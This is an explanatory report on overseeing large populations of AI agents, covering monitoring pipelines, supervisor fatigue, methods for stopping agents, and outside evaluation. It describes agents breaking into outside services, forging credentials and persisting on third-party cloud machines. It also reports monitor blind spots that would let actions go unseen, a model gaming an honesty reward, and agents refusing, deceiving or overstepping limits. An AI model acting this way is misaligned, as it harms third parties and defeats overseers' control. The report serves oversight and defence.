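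Reviewing work afterwards lets people see the whole job without holding up the agents. Much of this review happens during ordinary work. Anthropic relies on staff to check Claude Mythos Preview's output because they know its habits, which include exaggerating research results and writing insecure code. But review can be slow. Webull reported that Claude agents refused parts of a task and nobody noticed until a manual review three days later. An agent working at ten times human speed could do 18 weeks of human work in those three days.

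Large reviews after the fact also depend heavily on AI. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for break-ins and flagged 9.2 million for closer review. One person spending five minutes on each flagged transcript would need more than 400 working years to read them all. Anthropic used its own models to work out what had happened.

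People do little of such a review themselves, as Anthropic's check of contractors' conversations shows. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant for internal testing switched off the biological filters on those conversations and stopped the system from recording what they would have flagged, according to *AI AgentSecurity & Supply Chain* (2026). About 50,000 people had 133 million exchanges with the models in that time. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message the contractors had sent. It flagged 1,197 transcripts, most of them from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate tests, and The Next Web reports that staff read the other 62 plus 30 of the tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse. The transcripts were of conversations with people rather than agents' work, but as in a review of agents' work, the result depends on the model having flagged the right transcripts.

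Anthropic still had those transcripts, but rud.is describes another case in which an employee's AI use was not logged. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started subagents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff discovered the subagents only because of the damage. Anthropic believes the subagent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm it.

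### Slowing agents at chosen points

A developer can give people more time by slowing only some of its agents. In the 1,000-agent research project described earlier, 700 experimenters could work at full speed in their sandboxes while the ten agents that release code waited for a person. The project would lose some time at the end but very little in the middle, where most of the work is.

In 2026 Anthropic paused training in its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, for models it had not yet released. The pause lasted several weeks, during which Anthropic built a new monitoring classifier. Most of the training then resumed, but some high-risk environments stayed paused until people could review them. Late review is a particular problem in training because the model may already have learned from behaviour the reviewer objects to.

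Pausing to review a model helps only if the problem shows up before the pause ends. Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview's alignment for 24 hours before using the model more widely as an agent inside the company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most concerning behaviour appeared only later, during monitored internal use. Long tasks on live networks are hard to reproduce in a day. The institute concluded that developers should rely more on gradual deployment and live monitoring, and should renew a model's authorisation regularly instead of granting it once.

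### What studies of human supervisors have found

These methods all depend on a person noticing what is wrong with an agent's work when they look at it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 software developers about how they supervise agents. The interviews took place in July and August 2025 and lasted about an hour each. Most of the developers had at least seven years' programming experience, and 12 used agents every day.

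The developers did a lot of their supervision before the agent started work, by writing standing instructions, listing things it must never delete, and drafting plans with it. They rarely watched it work, and most never looked at its reasoning while it ran. Correcting an agent halfway through was unreliable, and one developer described having to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

Most of the remaining effort went into reviewing finished code, which the developers found harder than reviewing code they had written themselves. Whenever an agent fixed one problem, they felt they had to recheck everything in case it had changed something else. To save time, they assumed that the agent had followed its plan, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed instead of reading, and trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One developer reviewed every line of a feature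 written in Go, thought they "looked legit", and released it, though he hadn't known the language a month earlier.

The study shows what experienced people do when they have more code than they can read, but it did not measure how many mistakes they miss. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at the same large technology company as the researchers. Participants also gave their agents fairly small tasks, which may be why they saw little need to watch the agents. Someone responsible for a hundred agents on week-long projects would have much more to review and probably less idea of what each agent was doing.

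*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising agents makes people worse at it. A supervisor faces a stream of requests, nearly all of them harmless, and stops paying close attention. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, makes the supervisor even more likely to approve them. The supervisor also does less of the underlying work and gradually loses the skill needed to judge it. When something serious happens, it is likely to be a rare case that requires both attention and skill. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983.

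Agents may also learn from their supervisors' lapses. If a developer trains a model on what users approve, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident, the model learns to sound confident. This could happen without anyone intending it.

The evidence for fatigue is fairly good, and includes the waning attention of Claude Code users, but the evidence for a lasting loss of skill is weaker. Much of it comes from other kinds of automation, self-reports, and early studies, such as one that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Nobody has yet followed supervisors of agents for years to see how their judgement changes.

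Mitchell and colleagues considered the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They replied that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in the middle of a plan they have to keep track of. The difference is real, but the 17 developers evidently were adapting. Dhanorkar and colleagues called the developers' shortcuts necessary adaptations rather than laziness. Samir Passi worked on both papers, so their similar conclusions aren't independent. Whether a shortcut is sensible depends on what the agent can damage, so it is reasonable to skim the code for a prototype but not a change to the monitoring system.

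Mitchell and colleagues argue for several remedies but don't test them. Some require few resources. A reviewer can write down their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. Managers can plant known errors in the agents' output and give reviewers who miss them a break or more training. Agents can present related changes together, so that reviewers see the whole plan instead of approving it piece by piece. Reviewers can also take turns doing the work without AI, and shouldn't gain from the approvals they give. But tracking how long people take over each review is a form of workplace surveillance, and early evidence suggests that users dislike tools that make them think harder.

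The EU's AI Act requires people who oversee high-risk systems to be able to spot anomalies, resist automation bias and override the system. Gardhouse and colleagues find this requirement a poor fit for agents meant to work largely without people. An agent may not count as high-risk under the Act, and the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

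### From a flag to a decision

A reviewer who spots a problem needs either the authority to act or a quick way to escalate it to someone who has that authority. Escalation broke down at OpenAI in early July, when staff wiped the agents' earlier message board but the people in charge didn't know it had existed.

Anthropic described its own process in an April 2026 risk report. Monitors flag suspicious exchanges, and a second automated stage filters out common false alarms, summarises what is left and passes on the most worrying cases. Researchers read about 50 trajectories a week, each a record of one agent's work. They report anything strange on the company's internal Slack, and staff decide how much effort to put into investigating it. They are more likely to put a large team on a major problem than on a rare failure that seems unlikely to lead to serious harm. Much of this work happens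 partly in person, which makes it harder for a model to interfere.

The public description includes no deadline for first reviewing a flag and doesn't specify who can order agents to stop. That may be adequate for a company studying how its models behave, but it is a loose arrangement for stopping an agent during an attack.

Anthropic disclosed the limits of its testing. It planted five transcripts from an internal exercise in a day's traffic, and the second stage forwarded four of them. With so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 99%. Anthropic did not repeat the test for its other monitor, or test the whole process against transcripts written to evade it. It also did not evaluate how well its investigations identify misaligned models or find a remedy, and it warned that the investigations might miss subtle cases.

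Mythos Preview twice accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The monitor flagged both incidents, but the pipeline didn't pass either one on to a researcher, probably because Anthropic had designed its second stage to look for more dangerous behaviour.

GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* recommends that developers publish the share of staged attacks that reach human review. OpenAI has reported that its monitor flags every transcript that employees flag independently, but GovAI points out that this means little if employees notice only the obvious cases. Charnock and colleagues say that during training, people at Anthropic review only part of what the automated systems flag.

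Even a reliable process needs spare staff. In a simple model of a queue, if λ flags arrive each hour at random and a reviewer can handle μ an hour, the average wait before anyone opens a flag is

λ / (μ(μ − λ)) hours.

If a reviewer can handle four flags an hour and receives three, each flag waits 45 minutes on average before the reviewer opens it. If 3.8 arrive each hour, the average wait rises to 4.75 hours, even though the reviewer is still idle 5% of the time. An agent working at ten times human speed could do more than a 40-hour week of human work during that wait. A burst of flags from many agents would make the delay much longer.

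The person who opens a flag should be able to pause that agent without asking anyone, since an unnecessary pause usually does much less harm than a late one. A decision to stop hundreds of agents may need someone more senior, but then that person has to be reachable at night, when the agents are still working.

### AI systems as supervisors

Only AI supervisors can keep pace with a large population of agents, and they already decide most of what people see. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of the internal traffic it read, and the second stage discarded 95% of those flags. If the same rates applied to the 130 billion tokens in the first example, and flagged activity was of average length, 65 million tokens a day would remain, enough to occupy about 400 full-time readers. To reduce that to 50 trajectories a week, AI systems also have to rank and summarise what is left, and a researcher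 who reads only the summary may miss a problem.

The objection is that a supervisor may have the same faults as the agents it supervises. It might deliberately cover for them or make the same mistakes. Anthropic thought deliberate collusion unlikely. Its researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts from training and testing, a substantial minority of which they had chosen at random or by other methods that didn't rely on a model's scores. They found few important misses and no sign that a model had tampered with the scoring.

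Anthropic also ran small tests of whether a model acting as a monitor would overlook bad behaviour by another copy of itself. Nothing concerning happened, but Anthropic acknowledged that the scenarios were probably not very realistic. Claude Opus 4.6 did most of the grading, so the results depend largely on one Claude model's judgement of how another monitored a copy of itself. The researchers' own reading is better evidence, though it covered only a tiny fraction of the activity.

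Shared mistakes are a more immediate worry than a conspiracy. The AI readers in the July investigation often adopted the agents' point of view without any evident plan to protect them. Some habits of the 17 developers would make this worse. One developer gave two agents the same prompt and felt safer when they agreed, although separately trained models often make the same mistake.

Another weak point is that Anthropic's monitoring depends to a significant extent on its models not knowing where the gaps are. When staff asked Mythos Preview to guess the most important weaknesses, it didn't name the ones they were most concerned about. But a developer that uses its models to build and run the monitoring will find it increasingly hard to hide those weaknesses from them.

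A supervisor trained by a different company would probably share fewer blind spots with the agents. But the developer would have to run a competitor's model on its most sensitive records, either by sending the records to the competitor or by persuading the competitor to hand over the model's weights. Developers may find it easier to train a separate supervisor themselves, though this would help less.

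People can't replace the AI supervisors, but they can check them by planting cases they already know the answer to and by reading some activity that no AI has selected. They can also reserve certain decisions for themselves, such as whether to widen an agent's permissions or change the monitoring system. Those decisions should be rare enough for a person to spend an hour on each, and an AI supervisor that got one wrong could weaken the checks on every other agent.

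## Stopping the agents and undoing what they did

A supervisor needs a way to stop all of the agents. This is fairly simple when one model runs behind one service, because the operator can refuse new requests and end responses in progress, leaving only the weights stored on disk. OpenAI had such a case in 2026 with a model trained for long tasks. According to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), limited internal use revealed new kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build better tests.

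In a population, ending the agents that the operator can see may leave a good deal behind:

- Subagents can carry on after the agent that started them has ended.
- A program that an agent started on another machine, such as a training run, no longer needs the agent.
- Scheduled tasks can start new agents hours or days later.
- Credentials work until they expire or someone withdraws them, and any agent with a copy can use them.
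- Copies of the model, or programs that agents left behind, may be running on computers the operator doesn't control.

In July, for example, OpenAI's agents took control of part of an application on Modal's cloud and kept it as a base for later attacks. Ending the agents' runs at OpenAI would not have removed anything they had left on Modal's cloud.

### Ways to stop a population

The gentlest way to stop an agent is to ask it to finish. The agent can then save its work and release the files it shares with others, but it can also ignore the request.

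Asking agents to stop works less well when they have to pass the order on. Suppose one agent starts ten subagents, each of those starts ten more, and so on for six levels, with a million agents at the bottom. If each agent has a 99% chance of receiving the order from the one above and obeying it, about 94% of the bottom level stops (0.99⁶) and nearly 59,000 agents keep working. A safer method is for the software that starts agents to keep a list of every agent and its subagents, and to end them all directly. It should block new agents first, because agents may otherwise start more subagents while it works through the list.

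An agent with a fixed lifespan stops by default unless something allows it to continue. The software might end each agent after an hour unless a separate system renews its permission to run. If the operator loses contact with some machines, the agents there still stop within the hour, provided the machines enforce the limit themselves. A million agents would need about 280 renewals a second, which is easy for a computer. The operator can also make renewal depend on working monitors, so that agents don't run for long unwatched. The main drawback is that a fault in the renewal system stops everyone's work. A project can also outlast the agents working on it. In July, one agent continued another's work from a file of notes, so an operator has to freeze the places where agents leave things for their successors.

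Caps on the number of agents and their computing power limit how many agents the operator might have to stop. The failures Reid and colleagues examine include populations of agents that replicate or take over shared infrastructure. If every agent started another each hour, a population of one would reach a cap of 1,000 within ten hours and stop growing. Software outside the agents' control has to enforce the cap, as with chip budgets.

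Withdrawing credentials cuts agents off from the services they use, though sessions already open may continue. Agents may also have credentials that the operator doesn't know about. On July 13, OpenAI's agents obtained the key that one service used to sign credentials and used it to forge administrator credentials. In such a case the operator has to replace the key, because cancelling individual credentials would not prevent new forgeries.

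Cutting the network stops agents from messaging one another or reaching anything outside. They can still work within their own machines, and the operator also loses access unless it has a separate control connection. Cutting the power stops everything on a machine, including any monitors and customers' jobs, and erases working memory that investigators may need. When the power returns, the machine may restart its old jobs automatically.

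| Measure | Does it need the agents' cooperation? | What it can leave running |
|---|---|---|
| Request to finish | Yes | Any agent that ignores it |
| Order that agents pass to their subagents | Yes | Everything below an agent that doesn't pass it on |
| Shutdown by the software that starts agents | No | Agents and programs missing from its list |
| Fixed lifespan | No | Agents whose time isn't up; programs they started elsewhere |
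| Cap on numbers and computing power | No | Every agent within the cap |
| Withdrawing credentials | No | Computation, open sessions, and access through unknown or forged credentials |
| Cutting the network | No | Work inside each machine; programs elsewhere |
| Cutting the power | No | Programs elsewhere; jobs that restart later |

The measures marked "No" are independent of the agents only if the agents can't change the software that enforces them. In July, agents gained full administrator access to a cluster that supported OpenAI's sandboxes. An agent with that sort of access might be able to extend its own lifespan or restart itself.

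After the attack, OpenAI also quarantined the research model's weights. This makes it harder to start new instances, but it doesn't stop those still running, because their machines have already loaded the weights.

How far these measures reach depends on who governs the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers. In the first, one organisation governs every agent and can act on the whole system alone. In the second, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, so none of them can stop everything without the others. The third is the open internet, which has no central authority. A developer's internal agents belong in the first tier, but OpenAI's agents moved into the third when they reached other companies' machines.

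This is a problem for laws that rely on a kill switch. The EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act rests on the tacit assumption that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, fairly stable risks, and a clear division of responsibility among the people involved. A stop button suits such a system, but when a population of agents starts its own subagents and uses other companies' services, someone first has to work out what the button would stop. Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that regulators who check only intermittently lack the tools to intervene in what agents are doing.

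### Why rollback is hard

Stopping the agents leaves their work in place, but some of it is easy to reverse. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview, then in training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had never mentioned one, and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic returned to a version of the model saved before it learned these habits, changed the training tasks, and resumed, losing three days of training. This worked because Anthropic had kept that earlier version and knew roughly when the habits had begun.

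Restoring a clean copy isn't enough if the cause remains, as OpenAI found when it rebuilt its shared service after the outage in early July. OpenAI's timeline lists the rebuilt service and the agents' return to the internet, with a new message board, on the same day. OpenAI had removed what the agents had made, but the model still had the same habits and the service had other flaws.

Some acts can't be reversed. During the attack, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol copied some private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. The company could delete the dataset, but not any copies that other people had already downloaded.

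Damage to third parties is even harder to undo. A developer has no saved copy of their systems and usually no right to change them, so it can only tell the affected organisations what it knows. By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The review that led to those warnings began after the July attack, so some organisations may have waited months to be told.

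Later work can also depend on bad work. Suppose a faulty result is used in two new pieces of work the next day, and each of those is used in two more the day after. If this continues, 254 pieces of work depend on the fault within a week. To find them, the operator needs a record of what each agent read as well as what it wrote. Without that record, the operator can discard everything produced since the fault, but would lose a great deal of good work. At the rate Anthropic reported for August, its agents make more than 200 million decisions a week.

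Operators can make more of the agents' actions reversible, for instance by keeping deleted files for a month or by holding outgoing emails for an hour so that someone can cancel them. But delaying an email also delays any agent that needs the reply.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped valuable work in 2026.

| Developer and period | What stopped | For how long | What continued |
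|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from July | Its best models' use in research clusters where they could run code or use tools with possible internet access | Lifted one workload at a time; many still paused on August 18 | A limited, more secure way to run code, restored fairly quickly |
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks; longer for the largest planned run | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
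| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until October 1 | Teams of agents that tested its defences |
| Anthropic, summer | Cyber evaluations of unreleased models by outside partners, and briefly its own | Over by August 31 | Other work |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks; some still off on August 31 | Lower-risk environments |
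| Anthropic, from November | Initial training of its next flagship model | At least six weeks | Smaller-scale research |

OpenAI hurriedly began ending the hacking tests on July 19 or 20 (accounts differ by a day), then restricted its best models across its research clusters. Its later two-week training pause was more deliberate. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller-scale training continued while the largest planned runs stayed on hold, as they still were on August 26. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new, more secure environments first. Its August account mentioned "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure for either.

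The September pause was broader. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* linked it to agents' behaviour on government websites, but OpenAI later attributed it to a research model that had used a configuration error to reach the internet. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, training resumed on October 1, after OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. OpenAI described the restart publicly on October 23.

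Even during this pause, some agents apparently kept running. Before it resumed training, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that they found vulnerabilities in almost every service that still had an outside connection. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without internet access and intends to keep doing so until it has adequate safeguards. It also expects to need more pauses, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*.

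Anthropic's summer pauses were narrower. Before it resumed its own cyber evaluations, it added a classifier that blocks an attempted escape before the agent's command runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asked outside evaluators to adopt stricter practices, including monitoring that can end a test. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on these changes, says pausing the training environments was plausibly much more expensive than pausing the evaluations. That seems right, because the training produces Anthropic's next models.

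In late November, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying the initial training of its next flagship model from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that he said no incident had prompted the delay, and that he would extend it if security hadn't improved enough by January. Anthropic had already moved dozens of engineers to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Amodei expected smaller-scale research to make up for only some of the lost time.

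None of these was a general halt. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) relays an Axios report that people at both companies were debating whether to stop training more advanced models, but neither company had announced that it would. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month.

The pauses are good evidence that developers can give up days or weeks of work when they are worried enough, but much weaker evidence that they can stop agents that resist being stopped. The companies mostly suspended or postponed training and tests that they had started themselves, on machines they controlled. The July stop was closer to a real test, but OpenAI's August timeline ends when the company began stopping the runs and gives no time by which it had confirmed that all of them were off.

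### When the company depends on its agents

The more agents speed up a developer's research, the more progress it loses for each hour they are off. Suppose agents make research go s times as fast as it would go without them. If the agents stop for t days and people carry on at the old pace, the company loses as much progress as people alone would make in (s − 1)t days, while competitors that keep their agents on lose none. With s at 1.9, close to METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving, an 11-day stop loses about ten days of unaided progress. If s were 10, the loss would be 99 days. People might also work more slowly than they did before they had agents, because they have lost practice or don't know the code that agents wrote.

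The larger these losses are, the more convincing a warning has to be to justify a stop. Suppose a stop causes losses of C and, if the warning is real, prevents damage of H. The stop is worthwhile when the probability that the warning is real is greater than C/H. If dependence on the agents makes C ten times larger, managers who weigh only these two amounts will want ten times the probability before they act. They may also be tempted to underestimate H, since much of the damage may fall on other people.

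A developer can reduce this pressure by setting its rules before an emergency. When OpenAI's monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. OpenAI has also been writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, and it ultimately wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases.

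Automatic shutdown makes most sense for small groups of agents. In the earlier example of a million transcripts a day, the monitor raised 1,080 flags, most of them false. Stopping just the flagged agents would interrupt about 0.1% of the work, while stopping every agent at each flag would mean a shutdown every 80 seconds on average. Stopping more agents should therefore require stronger evidence, such as many similar flags at once.

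A company can also depend on agents for its security. OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. If it then had to stop every agent, it would also stop the ones defending it. It could keep a small group of defensive agents running on separate machines, using an older model and a separate off switch, although a flaw shared by both models could still affect them.

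Older models can make other stops less disruptive. In November, Anthropic introduced a 14-day wait before a new frontier model can help to build its successors. During the wait, its researchers could presumably still use the previous model, so the company would lose only the new model's advantage over it. But UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) points out that Amodei himself had recommended 60 to 90 days, and attributes the shorter wait to commercial pressure.

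### A drill for stopping agents

An operator can find out whether its stop works by practising on part of the population. For the 1,000-agent research project described earlier, a drill might go like this:

1. Count the agents in two ways, from the list kept by the software that starts them and from a separate measurement of chip use. Explain any difference before going further.
2. Plant 50 harmless test items that do nothing except report that they are still running. They should include subagents whose parent has ended, scheduled tasks, programs on rented machines, and agents with instructions to ignore any request to stop. Plant a few spare credentials and one faulty result as well.
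3. Without warning, and preferably at night, tell the person on duty to stop the project. Time how long they take to find someone with the authority to do so, if they don't have it themselves.
4. Block new agents, end the existing ones, withdraw their credentials and cut their network connections. Do not ask the agents for help. Save the records before shutting down any machines.
5. Watch for chip use, network traffic and attempts to use the old credentials. Continue for longer than the longest lifespan and the longest scheduled delay, because an agent due to start on Monday won't appear on Friday night.
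6. Restore the project from a copy made before the faulty result, and trace everything that depended on that result.
7. Have someone other than the project's manager approve the restart.

The operator should record the time from the stop order to the last sign of activity. If all 50 test items stop, the true escape rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. With 300 items, the limit falls to about 1%. The test agents only imitate disobedience. A capable agent that wanted to keep running might find a route that nobody had planted, so the operator should also have a red team try to keep something running through the stop.

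A control system that can stop 1,000 agents at once in a drill might fail with 30,000. The operator should repeat the drill with larger groups and cap the agent population at no more than the largest number it has managed to stop.

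## Checking a developer's oversight from outside

When a developer runs its own shutdown drills, it also judges the results. Most of what the public knows about monitors' coverage and catch rates also comes from the companies that run them, and outsiders can check it only with those companies' permission. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to give that permission, on very different terms.

### Why testing the model isn't enough

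Outside evaluators have mostly worked through an API, an interface that lets software send text to a model and receive its replies. This is a reasonable way to test whether a model can write malicious code or will refuse to. Testing through an API doesn't show how many copies the developer is running, what they can reach, which services they share, whether a monitor reads their transcripts, or how long a flag waits before a person reviews it. In July, an evaluator testing the model this way would not have discovered the shared service or the missing monitors, because both were part of OpenAI's systems.

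These tests also tend to come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that evaluators often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Developers use their models internally long before that, and OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most of the July attack.

A developer could build a replica of its internal systems for outsiders to test remotely. Charnock and colleagues object that evaluators would struggle to verify the replica, which would also go out of date whenever the developer changed its agents' tools or permissions. When METR found a way to disguise an agent's activity at Anthropic, it called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure. Engineers who hadn't noticed the flaw might well have left it out of a replica.

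### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed agents inside four companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chain of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI, and how fast its models were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company on which non-public information could be published, and then wrote the public report. Because METR assessed companies rather than particular models, it can repeat the assessment at regular intervals instead of waiting for a model release.

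METR asked whether agents could start a rogue deployment, and whether they could keep it going if the company tried to stop it. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity, and summarised it in its *Progress Report* (2026).

"Means" covers what agents could do. They could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to verify. They did much worse at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an adversary would do.

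On motive, METR found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or make it look finished. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* counts 44 such incidents in the report. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

Opportunity depended on the companies' safeguards. Their monitors had caught many cases of harmful behaviour, but they varied in quality, and a determined attacker could disable or fool them. The best models still had to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, which helped.

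METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make it highly robust. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

The reassuring half of this conclusion depends largely on what agents couldn't yet do, which is why METR expected robustness to increase substantially within months. The reassuring half also assumes the company is looking for problems. In July, OpenAI took nine days to connect the attack on Hugging Face with its own agents.

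The companies could not veto the public report, an improvement on some earlier agreements. But until a company approved the use of its information, it could have left the exercise without anyone outside knowing. The companies could also redact or anonymise what they had shared. METR admitted that it set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It also dropped some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. A reader therefore can't tell which of the four companies had the weakest monitoring.

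METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. The inside assessments it published in October and November each covered a single company.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. The assessments completed in 2026 came close to this in some ways and fell well short in others.

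| Subject and period | Evaluators | What they could use | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's monitoring, March | One METR researcher, for three weeks | Live internal systems | Only part of the monitoring |
| OpenAI's monitoring, July 21 to August 11 | One researcher each from METR and Redwood Research | Code, documents and some technical staff | Only a broad summary made public |
| The July attack, July 29 to August 16 | Three investigators, for six days on site | About 1,300 transcripts, the agents' messages, and OpenAI staff | Fixed dates and questions; no use of the main model |
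| Speed of research at Anthropic, August to October | A small METR team, for 11 weeks | Internal data and roughly 15 interviews | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence |

A member of Anthropic's staff proposed the March assessment. One person found several serious gaps in three weeks, including the missing subagents, so a larger team would probably have found more.

The investigators of the July attack originally had two days at OpenAI. The company invited them back twice, first to answer questions about the data and then to give them a fuller set of transcripts. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in free API credits. To read all the transcripts themselves in six eight-hour days, the three of them would have had to spend less than seven minutes on each, and many were extremely long. They delegated most of the analysis to AI agents, which Wijk and colleagues called "often-unreliable".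 According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Greenblatt later wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

The agreement limited the investigators to seven questions and to dates that OpenAI chose. It excluded the earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's planned remedies. The investigators also couldn't run the research model behind most of the attack, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use that model either.

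OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. It allowed 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' chains of thought, while the private report contained more than 100. The investigators said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the redactions they noted.

Critics thought the terms left OpenAI too much control, and Mother Jones judged the result "not exactly a complete study". The investigation also fell short of the standard METR had set beforehand. The Decoder reports that METR had called for outsiders to be able to run every model involved in a serious incident and search the training data for its causes. METR thought this could take weeks or months, but accepted that a narrower inquiry could establish basic facts sooner.

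In the report, Wijk and colleagues had explained that they didn't want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. They acknowledged that this concern had affected their judgement when drafting the report and negotiating redactions, but they stood by their conclusions. They also praised OpenAI for answering their questions and sharing more data when asked. Their concern was a good reason to accept the terms, but it also supports the critics' case, because evaluators who depend on developers to invite them back have a reason to soften their criticism.

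The separate review of OpenAI's monitoring produced a 61-page report for the company and a much shorter public summary. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the reviewers found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. They also had no right to disclose OpenAI's redactions independently.

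Anthropic's redactions were larger but more visible. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, and includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR also lacked unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models.

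Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. That is a fair reason to redact a study of research speed, but competitors could learn little from the share of a company's agents that go unmonitored, so it would be a poor reason to hide that figure.

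METR took part in all four assessments. Whatever METR tends to overlook, it may have overlooked at both companies.

### The case for permanent evaluators

In a September 2026 proposal led by the research organisation GovAI, Charnock and colleagues recommended that developers host embedded evaluators continuously. A three-week test in March shows little about a system in August. Anthropic soon closed the gap with subagents, but a careless update could open another just as quickly.

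Under the proposal, evaluators would examine at least how the developer monitors its internal agents, how it limits what those agents can reach, and how well aligned its models are. They would have the same access as employees who do similar work, and could get other information unless the developer gave a specific reason to refuse. They would publish a detailed report at least every quarter, and a serious incident would lead to a separate investigation. The developer could redact sensitive information but not findings it merely disliked, and the evaluators would tell readers whether the redactions affected their conclusions.

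A named senior employee would answer for the developer's response. Serious or unresolved problems would go to the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. As the system matured, evaluators would take the worst cases to a government body if the company's own governance had failed to deal with them.

Developers have reasons to hesitate about letting outside evaluators in. Evaluators might take trade secrets to a competitor, though company laptops, activity logs and a waiting period before changing jobs would reduce the risk. Some senior US bank examiners, for example, must wait a year after leaving their agency before accepting paid work from a bank they examined. Written findings can also end up in court. After a data breach at Capital One, a judge ordered the bank to hand over the report a security consultant had written for it.

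As long as assessments are voluntary, a developer that admits evaluators takes these risks while a more secretive competitor avoids them. Charnock and colleagues think developers will largely have to accept the risk of embarrassing findings, since assessments are meant to find problems. Developers would find this easier to accept if the law required all of them to be assessed. But few organisations are qualified to carry out assessments, so a sudden requirement might lead to shallow ones.

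### What Amodei and Altman promised

On September 12, 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators whether or not other companies did. Altman then promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access.

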